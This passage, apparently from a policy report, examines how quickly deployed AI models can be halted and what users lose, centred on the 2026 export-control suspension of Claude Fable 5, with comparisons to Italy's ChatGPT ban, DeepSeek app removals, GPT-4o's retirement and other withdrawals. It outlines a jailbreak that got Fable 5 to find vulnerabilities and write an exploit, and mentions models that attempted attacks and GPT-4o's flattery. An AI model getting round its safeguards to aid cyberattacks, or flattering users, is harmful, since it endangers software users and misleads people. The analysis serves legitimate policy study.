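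An order can cover these rivals if it applies to every hosted model above a stated level of capability and can be enforced against their operators. It then denies access to the capability until an open-weight model catches up. That lag is counted from the release of the first model with the capability, so if it is five months, a halt in the first week denies access for almost five months, and a halt after four months denies it for only one. The lags in the table suggest that even a prompt halt would work for months rather than years, although open-weight models could take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks.

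The developer of an open-weight model has some control over when its weights become public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. After publication, more people gain access to the capability as the hardware requirements fall. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

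A lead of a few months can help if defenders use it. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Fixing the flaws takes longer than finding them. Epoch researchers reported in October 2026 that they had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

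A halt may deny attackers less than the capability scores suggest. The joint assessment compared K3 with American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that ordinary customers don't get those versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten requests to develop an exploit. An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards may already prefer a weaker open-weight model, in which case halting the hosted model would take away a tool the attacker couldn't use.

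## A halt after three days: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by late evening on 12 June none of its customers could use it. The US government had put the model under export controls. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The same people gained, lost and regained access in little more than three weeks, so the case offers a rare chance to measure how quickly a halt takes effect and what users lose.

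### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Businesses could connect to Fable 5 almost immediately. LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that passes a company's requests to models from many developers. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, most administrators only had to reload a price list to reach Fable 5 through Anthropic, Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A halt therefore had to cover four services almost from the start.

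Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told the government, according to a person close to the White House quoted in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

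On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the company's side of what followed. At 1 pm Eastern time, someone from the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Anthropic didn't take them down. A legal order arrived in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours later.

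The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, although the letter didn't require that. An authority can halt a model for selected users only if the operator already knows who they are.

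The government could move this fast partly because of the kind of order it chose. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, later told a House committee that these letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do, and that this one had not (S&P Global, 2026). A process with published reasons and a right of reply would probably have taken longer.

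The shutdown did little to test whether resellers would cooperate. Anthropic needed Amazon's help to stop the model on Bedrock, but Amazon had itself raised the alarm. A reseller that disagreed with the order, or was outside American jurisdiction, might have taken longer.

### The dispute over the order

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Semafor also reported a concern that China could copy Fable 5's abilities through distillation. Officials also said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). If they were right, anyone with a Claude account could have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too risky for general release without stronger safeguards.

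Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the jailbreak had uncovered only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. After then reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

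Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They don't show whether the same technique would have worked on harder tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the company ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial reason to want the model back. When Just Security examined the case, the government had not made its order or its reasons public, so outsiders couldn't compare the two sides' evidence.

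An administration official responded to the comparison with weaker models by saying that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the capability level Mythos had reached (Fortune (2026)). That is a reason to worry about what a successful jailbreak might release, but it is not evidence that this jailbreak had released it.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked Lutnick to lift the controls. According to The Decoder, they argued that the two models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding security flaws. Anthropic does not go that far, and still claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its defence depends on Fable 5's safeguards holding back those abilities, while the experts' argument would apply even if the safeguards failed.

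What the halt achieved depends on which side is right. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost nothing, because Opus 4.8 and the other models that could do the same remained available throughout. If the government is right, the halt denied attackers an ability that open-weight models would not match for months, going by the usual capability lag.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei had called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. Officials told Fox Business that the company had not taken their request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic disputed part of the officials' account, saying its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin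 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might resolve the dispute if a jailbreak-proof model proved impossible. To the extent that the order was a response to Anthropic's attitude, it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the model was.

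There is still a reasonable case for what the government did. It had a warning from a credible company, it couldn't quickly establish how far the jailbreak went, and the developer wouldn't withdraw the model in the meantime. A hosted model can be switched back on after a few weeks, but the damage from a serious cyberattack may not be reversible.

The same reasoning would apply to almost any new model. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic exaggerates a little, because a government could reserve recalls for the most capable models. But someone is almost certain to find a narrow jailbreak within days of a model's release, so finding one isn't enough to show that the model needs halting. An authority would also have to show that the jailbreak gives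 users a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

Using private letters may also make future warnings less likely. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models (Fortune). In Congress, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so under a statute with a transparent process.

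### Getting the models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, while the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense for a hosted model because the government could approve Mythos 5's few customers by name but couldn't do so for everyone using Fable 5.

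Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own apps and API on 1 July and promised to bring it back to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Both Anthropic and Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, give this date, though some web pages wrongly say that Fable 5 returned on 18 or 19 June.

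The model returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the episode continued to affect users after the halt ended.

The lifting of the controls doesn't show which side was right. The government could say it forced Anthropic to fix a dangerous weakness. But Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

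### How many people had used Fable 5

There is little public evidence about Fable 5's first three days. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic did not explain how it had counted them or say how many had tried the model, and because it was protesting against a recall, it had reason to quote the largest number it could. A claim that Fable 5 had twice as much use on OpenRouter as Opus 4.8 within 24 hours has no known primary source.

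Ramp's figure of 6 per cent of Anthropic tokens in Fable 5's first month came from paying businesses, but it may understate demand. If that month began on 9 June, customers could not use the model for 19 days of it.

The most detailed early records come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They cover a small group of people who started using the model immediately, so they can show how heavily keen users relied on it, but not how many people used it overall.

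### What happened to developers' work

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had credited Fable 5 in their pull requests during the model's first three days. A pull request is a proposed change to a project on GitHub, which someone with permission can merge into the project's code. To follow these developers, the paper used a line that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add to credit the model that helped. Developers sometimes include this line in the pull request's description.

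The table shows what these developers did before, during and after the suspension. The Fable 5 share counts only pull requests that credited Claude, while the last two columns cover all the pull requests the developers opened. Hua does not report a daily rate for the release days, so the figure of 10 is calculated from the study's totals.

| Period in 2026 | Named Fable 5 | Pull requests per developer per day | Merged within 7 days |
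|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, 26 May to 9 June | not yet available | 4.8 | 92.7% |
| Release days, 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | about 10 | 94.6% |
| Suspension, 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 5.0 | 91.8% |
| After the return, 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 5.2 | 90.5% |

The fall from 82.3 to 0.9 per cent is good independent evidence that the halt worked. The few remaining mentions don't necessarily mean anyone still had access, since some developers may have opened pull requests for code they had written earlier. Most of the work moved to Opus 4.8, which developers named in 74.6 per cent of the pull requests that credited Claude during the suspension.

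The developers seem to have been twice as active during the three release days, but this is weak evidence that Fable 5 made them faster. Hua chose developers who had opened a pull request with the model in those days, which favours people who happened to be busy then. Their activity also did not jump again when the model returned.

#### How the comparison works

To avoid mistaking the effect of a holiday or a change in Claude Code for an effect of the suspension, Hua used difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the group of interest. The controls were 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never credited Fable 5. If, for example, the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell by three percentage points when they lost the model and the controls' rate fell by two over the same days, only the remaining point would count as an effect of losing access.

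Hua's full model makes this comparison for individual pull requests:

$$\text{Merged}_{dt} = a_d + c_t + b_1\,\text{Before}_{dt} + b_2\,\text{Release}_{dt} + b_3\,\text{Return}_{dt} + e_{dt}$$

The left-hand side is 1 if a pull request that developer $d$ opened on day $t$ was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The term $a_d$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, $c_t$ for anything that affected everyone on the same day, and $e_{dt}$ for chance. "Before", "Release" and "Return" mark pull requests that the Fable 5 group opened before the release, in the release days and after the return. The suspension is the baseline, so $b_2$ and $b_3$ measure how much higher the group's merge rate was in the two periods with Fable 5 than during the suspension, after adjusting for the controls. Hua's main estimate is their average, $(b_2 + b_3)/2$.

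This measures the effect of access only if the two groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way without the government's order. The groups looked similar in the two weeks before the release, when 92.7 per cent of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were successful within seven days, against 91.5 per cent in a sample of the controls.

#### The results

Access to Fable 5 raised the seven-day merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The data are compatible with no effect, and also with about four extra merges per 100 pull requests.

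Hua also ran a placebo test, comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension. Neither group had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is compatible with zero but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure. The design can rule out a big loss from the halt but is too imprecise to detect a small one.

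Developers did not use Fable 5 for everything even when it was available. Hua adjusted for this by dividing the estimate by 0.54, the average increase in Fable 5's share across the two periods. This gave a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Most other versions of the analysis also found small effects. The one statistically significant result, a gain of 3.6 points, came from analysing all the pull requests and giving each developer equal weight. Because the main estimate gives more weight to the people who open the most pull requests, a typical developer may have lost more than it suggests.

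Ordinary upgrades gave similar results. Hua followed 1,208 developers through five other changes of Claude model in 2026, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This comparison is more precise than the one from a forced change, but less convincing because the developers chose when to switch. It suggests that moving between neighbouring versions has little effect on merge rate.

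Fable 5 had looked clearly better than Opus 4.8 in tests, scoring 80.0 per cent against 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tools jobs that the older model can already do, so the extra ability has little effect on finished work. If that is right, an authority can't use the model's lead on benchmarks to judge how much a halt will hurt.

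#### What merges can't measure

A merge is a weak test of quality in this sample. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests more closely and found that authors had merged 95 per cent themselves, and that 90 per cent had no approval from any other account. The median pull request took less than half an hour to merge. Even if Fable 5 wrote code that a careful reviewer would have recognised as better, the merge rate could easily have stayed the same. Merge rates were also above 90 per cent before the release, so they had little room to rise.

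The study can't measure how long the work took. If a developer needed five attempts with Opus 4.8 instead of two with Fable 5, it would still count one merged pull request. It also excludes the first weekend after the shutdown, because pull requests from those days might contain code written with Fable 5. That makes sense for comparing models, but it leaves out the days when people whose tools had just stopped working would have been most disrupted.

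Hua could study only public work on GitHub that credited Claude, and only about 1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests named the model in their descriptions. Of 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, 84 credited Claude in any of them. Some of the others may have moved to a rival's tool, which these records would not show. An analysis of all pull requests, whether or not they credited a model, found an even smaller effect of 0.5 points, but too few of them named Fable 5 for this to be a strong check.

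Fable 5's share may have been lower in July for reasons other than weaker demand. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly usage allowance on the model. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic extended this arrangement, which it had originally attributed to a shortage of computing power, to 19 July. Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. One developer also distorted the figure by using a custom credit line that named no model. That line appeared in more than a quarter of the group's July pull requests that credited Claude. Among those that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41 per cent. That is still only half its share in the release days, so many of these early adopters seem to have managed well enough without it.

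### Dependence after three days

Fable 5's users had an easy alternative in Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released it on 28 May, less than two weeks before Fable 5, and it remained available under the order. Someone using Claude Code could switch to it and continue with the same project.

Software that sent requests to Fable 5 automatically was harder to deal with. National Law Review advised companies to check for Fable 5 in their internal tools, customer workflows, model aliases and automatic routing. Hua's records from individual developers can't show how many such systems failed or how long they took to repair.

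The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, although far fewer organisations used it. Its customers were defending software and infrastructure, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. These customers could go back to an older model, but if Mythos 5 was better than every other model at finding vulnerabilities, they would have missed some that attackers might find later.

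Anthropic could probably have switched Fable 5 off just as quickly a year after release, but by then many customers would have tuned their instructions to the model and given it work that earlier models couldn't do. They might not have been able to go back to the previous version for long either, since Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 about 13 months after releasing it. Hua's small estimate doesn't apply to a halt that late, because it measures the loss of a new model among people who had been using its predecessor two weeks earlier and could still use it.

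## Other withdrawals of models already in use

Fable 5's users lost the model before they had time to build much around it. Other withdrawals came after longer use. Italians had been using ChatGPT for four months when they lost access in spring 2023, and some people had talked to GPT-4o for more than a year before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Most of these withdrawals affected only one country, customer or product, and people elsewhere could still use the model.

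### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally, and told it to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy on 31 March, 121 days after its launch, and returned on 28 April. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) gives these suspension dates, but some accounts count from 1 April, the first full day without ChatGPT. Law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023) note in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* that the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of April to comply, so the company met the deadline.

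Italy's ban covered ChatGPT but not the models behind it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working, and so did OpenAI's API. An Italian programmer used the API to build PizzaGPT, a website that offered a similar chatbot without a login.

#### Getting around the block

OpenAI recognised Italian visitors by their internet addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's address by sending their traffic through a server in another country, and many VPNs are free. Bolici and colleagues list the 25 searches whose association with ChatGPT rose fastest between 24 March and 4 May 2023. Eleven of them contain "VPN", and another is "pizzagpt".

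Bolici and colleagues also analysed 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT on X. Most people who expressed a view of the ban disliked it, and some helped each other get around it. The researchers conclude that such bans are probably ineffective, but the posts are weak evidence for this, because the researchers selected ones containing words such as "ban", "block" and "VPN", and because people who quietly stopped using ChatGPT had little reason to post about it.

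Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tried to measure evasion of the ban. They used data from other EU countries to predict how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban, and treated the difference between the prediction and the real figure as the ban's effect. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches were 52 points above the prediction, and they averaged 21 points above it that week. These points are on Google's relative scale, where 100 is the busiest day, so they don't show how many people searched.

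The same method showed that the number of Italian users of Tor bridges rose by 9 to 10 per cent. Tor hides where users are by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, and bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder to block. The number of people using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed. Few people use Tor, so even a 10 per cent rise could account for only a small part of ChatGPT's Italian audience. VPN companies publish no daily user counts, and nobody knows how many Italians got around the ban.

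The ban reduced AI use among financial analysts in Italy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by running analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Workplace rules may explain why the analysts didn't all switch to VPNs. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so the block was probably more effective in offices than at home.

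#### What developers lost

Three analyses of GitHub activity give very different estimates of the ban's effect on programmers. All three use difference-in-differences, the method Hua used for Fable 5, with developers in neighbouring or similar countries as the control group. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote the first two, and the second replaces the first.

| Analysis | Developers | Part of the ban covered | Effect on all developers | Effect on newer developers |
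|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | about 8,200 | first 2 working days | Releases down about 50% among those with a listed organisation | No significant change in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | first 4 working days | No significant change in output | About 8% more likely to be active |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | all 4 weeks | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

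The 50 per cent fall reported in the first version is small in absolute terms and very uncertain. It refers to releases, which are finished versions of software that a developer publishes for others to install. On a typical day, about 2.4 per cent of the developers with a listed organisation published one. The sample had roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so the estimated fall is about 12 releases a day, or 23 over the two days. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from about 9 to 91 per cent. Other measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

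*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses a sample more than four times as large and no longer relies on releases. On an average day, about 23 per cent of developers did some productive work on public projects. The ban changed this share by an estimated +0.6 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.9 to +2.1. One kind of routine work did decline, as the share of developers who closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about a third.

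Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, activity rose slightly and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The rise in activity loses most of its statistical significance after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the rise in accepted changes remains significant.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. They cite an experiment in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and participants missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. Both explanations depend on how good the chatbot was in early 2023. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in code, so there is little reason to expect a ban now would help beginners.

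*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. The researchers followed developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. The Italians differed somewhat at the outset, for example by opening fewer pull requests, so the researchers matched them with French and Portuguese developers who had similar profiles and past activity.

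The combined number of new projects, code changes and pull requests per developer fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy during the ban, relative to the matched group, with an interval of about 2 to 10 per cent. Among the newest quarter of developers, it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky missed the effect because they looked at only a few days. But when Bonabi and colleagues restricted their own analysis to the first week of the ban, they found a larger fall, 8.7 per cent. At least part of the disagreement must therefore come from something else, such as how each team counted output or which countries it used as controls.

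Their week-by-week estimates also suggest that the loss may not have been steady. Output fell by about 8 per cent in the first week, 3 per cent in the second, less than 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but the holiday fell on a Tuesday and many Italians probably took the Monday off too. The drop in the first week is therefore the clearest evidence of an effect, and it fits a short disruption while people found another way to work.

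#### Evasion and substitutes

If some developers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the measured loss is smaller than the loss to those who really went without it. In the simplest case, where a share $v$ of ChatGPT's users evade a ban and lose nothing,

$$\text{measured loss} = (1 - v) \times \text{loss with no evasion}$$

The measured loss of 6.4 per cent implies a loss without evasion of 9.6 per cent if a third of users evaded the ban, or 12.8 per cent if half did. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by analysing the first week separately, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then. But VPN searches jumped on the first working day, so many people were already looking for one that week.

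They also checked whether developers had switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in the others. They treated these results as similar and concluded that few developers had switched. But a smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if some had switched, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

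The two teams disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention Claude and Google's Bard, while Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither was available in Europe until after their study ended. They do not list Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was still available in Italy.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on ChatGPT would therefore have been a weaker test than a ban on all AI tools. Italy's ban was still a bigger change than most Fable 5 users faced. As Hua notes, studies of the ban compare having AI with not having it, whereas Fable 5's users mostly moved to a slightly weaker model. That may be why some researchers found a loss in Italy while Hua found no statistically significant loss.

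#### Effects on financial markets

Bertomeu and colleagues found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The fall was greatest among analysts whose earlier reports looked most like AI-assisted writing, which supports the idea that losing ChatGPT caused it. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier version of the work, found that the gap widened most for companies that few analysts followed.

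Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of that earlier version, reports that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. That is a large effect for losing access to a four-month-old chatbot for a month. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer, in which case the underperformance reflects expected regulation more than work that companies couldn't do in April 2023.

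### The DeepSeek app in Italy and South Korea

The Garante acted much sooner against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of R1, it asked the company what personal data its app collected. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

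In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February, 26 days after R1's release, at the request of the privacy regulator. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek through its website. The regulator advised users not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension, once DeepSeek changed how it handled Koreans' data.

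South Korea's removal of the app from stores limited its growth, but people who already had it could keep using it. Limiting growth was still useful because the app was adding users by the million. A regulator that acted in the first week would have left far fewer people with the app than one that acted in the fourth.

Neither country's action affected R1's weights, which stayed on Hugging Face. By 2 February other developers had already published more than 800 models derived from R1. This mattered little to the two regulators, because they were worried about personal data going to a company in China, and a copy of R1 on an Italian company's own server sends no data to DeepSeek. If they had instead been worried about what R1 could help people do, their measures would have achieved almost nothing while the weights stayed available.

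Italians and Koreans who lost the app could switch to ChatGPT or another free chatbot within minutes, so losing it probably did most of them little harm. No study comparable to those of the ChatGPT ban has measured that harm.

### GPT-4o and people who wanted one particular model

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT without warning on 7 August 2025, almost 15 months later, when GPT-5 became the default. Many users protested, and Altman said the next day that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. They did within days, but free users did not. The model had stayed available through the API, so people with a little programming skill could keep talking to it outside ChatGPT.

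Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. He also wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. Although GPT-5 did better on nearly every benchmark, many of those who protested missed GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking, and some described it as a friend.

This kind of dependence differs from that of a programmer who needs working code. Most of Fable 5's early users moved to Opus 4.8 and kept working. Someone who wants GPT-4o's personality can't get it from a better model, and rewriting their instructions for the new model may restore only part of it. The traits users missed were also close to the flattery that had led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The people most exposed to a harmful trait like this may be the ones who most resist a halt aimed at it.

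A usage figure from OpenAI is a better guide than the protests to how many people felt this way. On 29 January 2026, when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so that is at most 900,000 people. But only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and OpenAI had a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, so the share among those who could choose it may have been nearly 2 per cent. These users had to select the model from a menu instead of accepting the default, which suggests that most of them wanted it quite strongly.

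OpenAI went ahead with the retirement despite new protests. It gave 15 days' notice, but subscribers had known since August that the company saw GPT-5 as the replacement. Those six months probably reduced dependence more than the two weeks' notice did, because people without a strong preference had time to switch to the newer models. The first removal had cut off everyone at once, including people in the middle of a project, and OpenAI reversed it almost immediately.

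### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, but in February 2026 it labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic had refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, and President Trump told other federal agencies to stop using them too.

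Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department up to six months to move to other suppliers, an oddly long time for something the government described as a security risk. If officials had believed that Claude might fail or act against them in a military system, they would have had good reason to switch it off that week, whatever the disruption. The long phase-out suggests that the department relied heavily on Claude, that the dispute was mainly about who sets the terms of use, or both.

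Replacing a model in military systems also takes longer than changing the model name in an API request. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a new model needs its own installation and security approval before anyone can use it there. Contractors have to find out where their products and suppliers use Claude, including in tools that aren't labeled as using it.

Anthropic sued in March 2026. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's directive and the designation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Because the two courts ruled differently, it was hard for contractors to tell whether they had to remove Claude and, if so, how quickly.

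The government kept dealing with Anthropic even while one department was trying to remove its models. In June, four months after the label, the Commerce Department let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5, its most capable model, to approved customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the customers the department approved included government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote at the time that his talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress".

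Only customers connected to the government were affected. Everyone else could keep using Claude, so this was a buyer's decision to stop using a product rather than a halt of the model. It is useful mainly as evidence of how long a large organisation thinks it needs to change suppliers.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. It had been an OpenAI customer for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that SpaceX had announced the $60 billion deal in June. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later.

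OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It cited court testimony in which Elon Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop supplying a product that now belonged to a rival.

The 76-day notice period came from the contract. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it gave the maximum notice the agreement allowed so that developers could keep access for as long as possible. This applied only to models that Cursor's users already had. OpenAI refused to supply Cursor with any future models, including GPT-6 Astra, which was about to be released. OpenAI was most worried about this model, which it said required a new level of accountability.

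Cursor's users could keep using OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could enter their own API key, which sends requests to OpenAI under the user's account instead of Cursor's. They would have to pay OpenAI separately, and the key wouldn't work with autocomplete or background agents. They could also install Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, as an extension inside Cursor. OpenAI recommended this because it was ending its relationship with Cursor's owner but wanted to keep the developers.

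Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of the tool's user traffic. That suggests the loss was small, though Truell had reason to reassure customers. The share of users affected could be larger, because a developer who turns to an OpenAI model once a week for a difficult bug adds little traffic. For most users the easiest response was to pick another model from Cursor's menu. Engadget reports that, soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

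The date in OpenAI's notice was only a proposal. Cursor could end the arrangement sooner, and Truell said the two companies were in talks to resolve the dispute. Whatever the outcome, the notice shows how much time OpenAI was prepared to give customers it considered innocent while withdrawing from a company it didn't trust.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the withdrawals by how long people had been using the model and how much warning they had. For DeepSeek's app, the time in use runs from the release of R1.

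| Withdrawal | Time in use | Notice | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 months | about a day | The API, Copilot, and ChatGPT through a VPN |
| DeepSeek app in Italy | 10 days | none | R1's weights and services run by other companies |
| DeepSeek app in South Korea | 26 days | none | Installed apps, the website and R1's weights |
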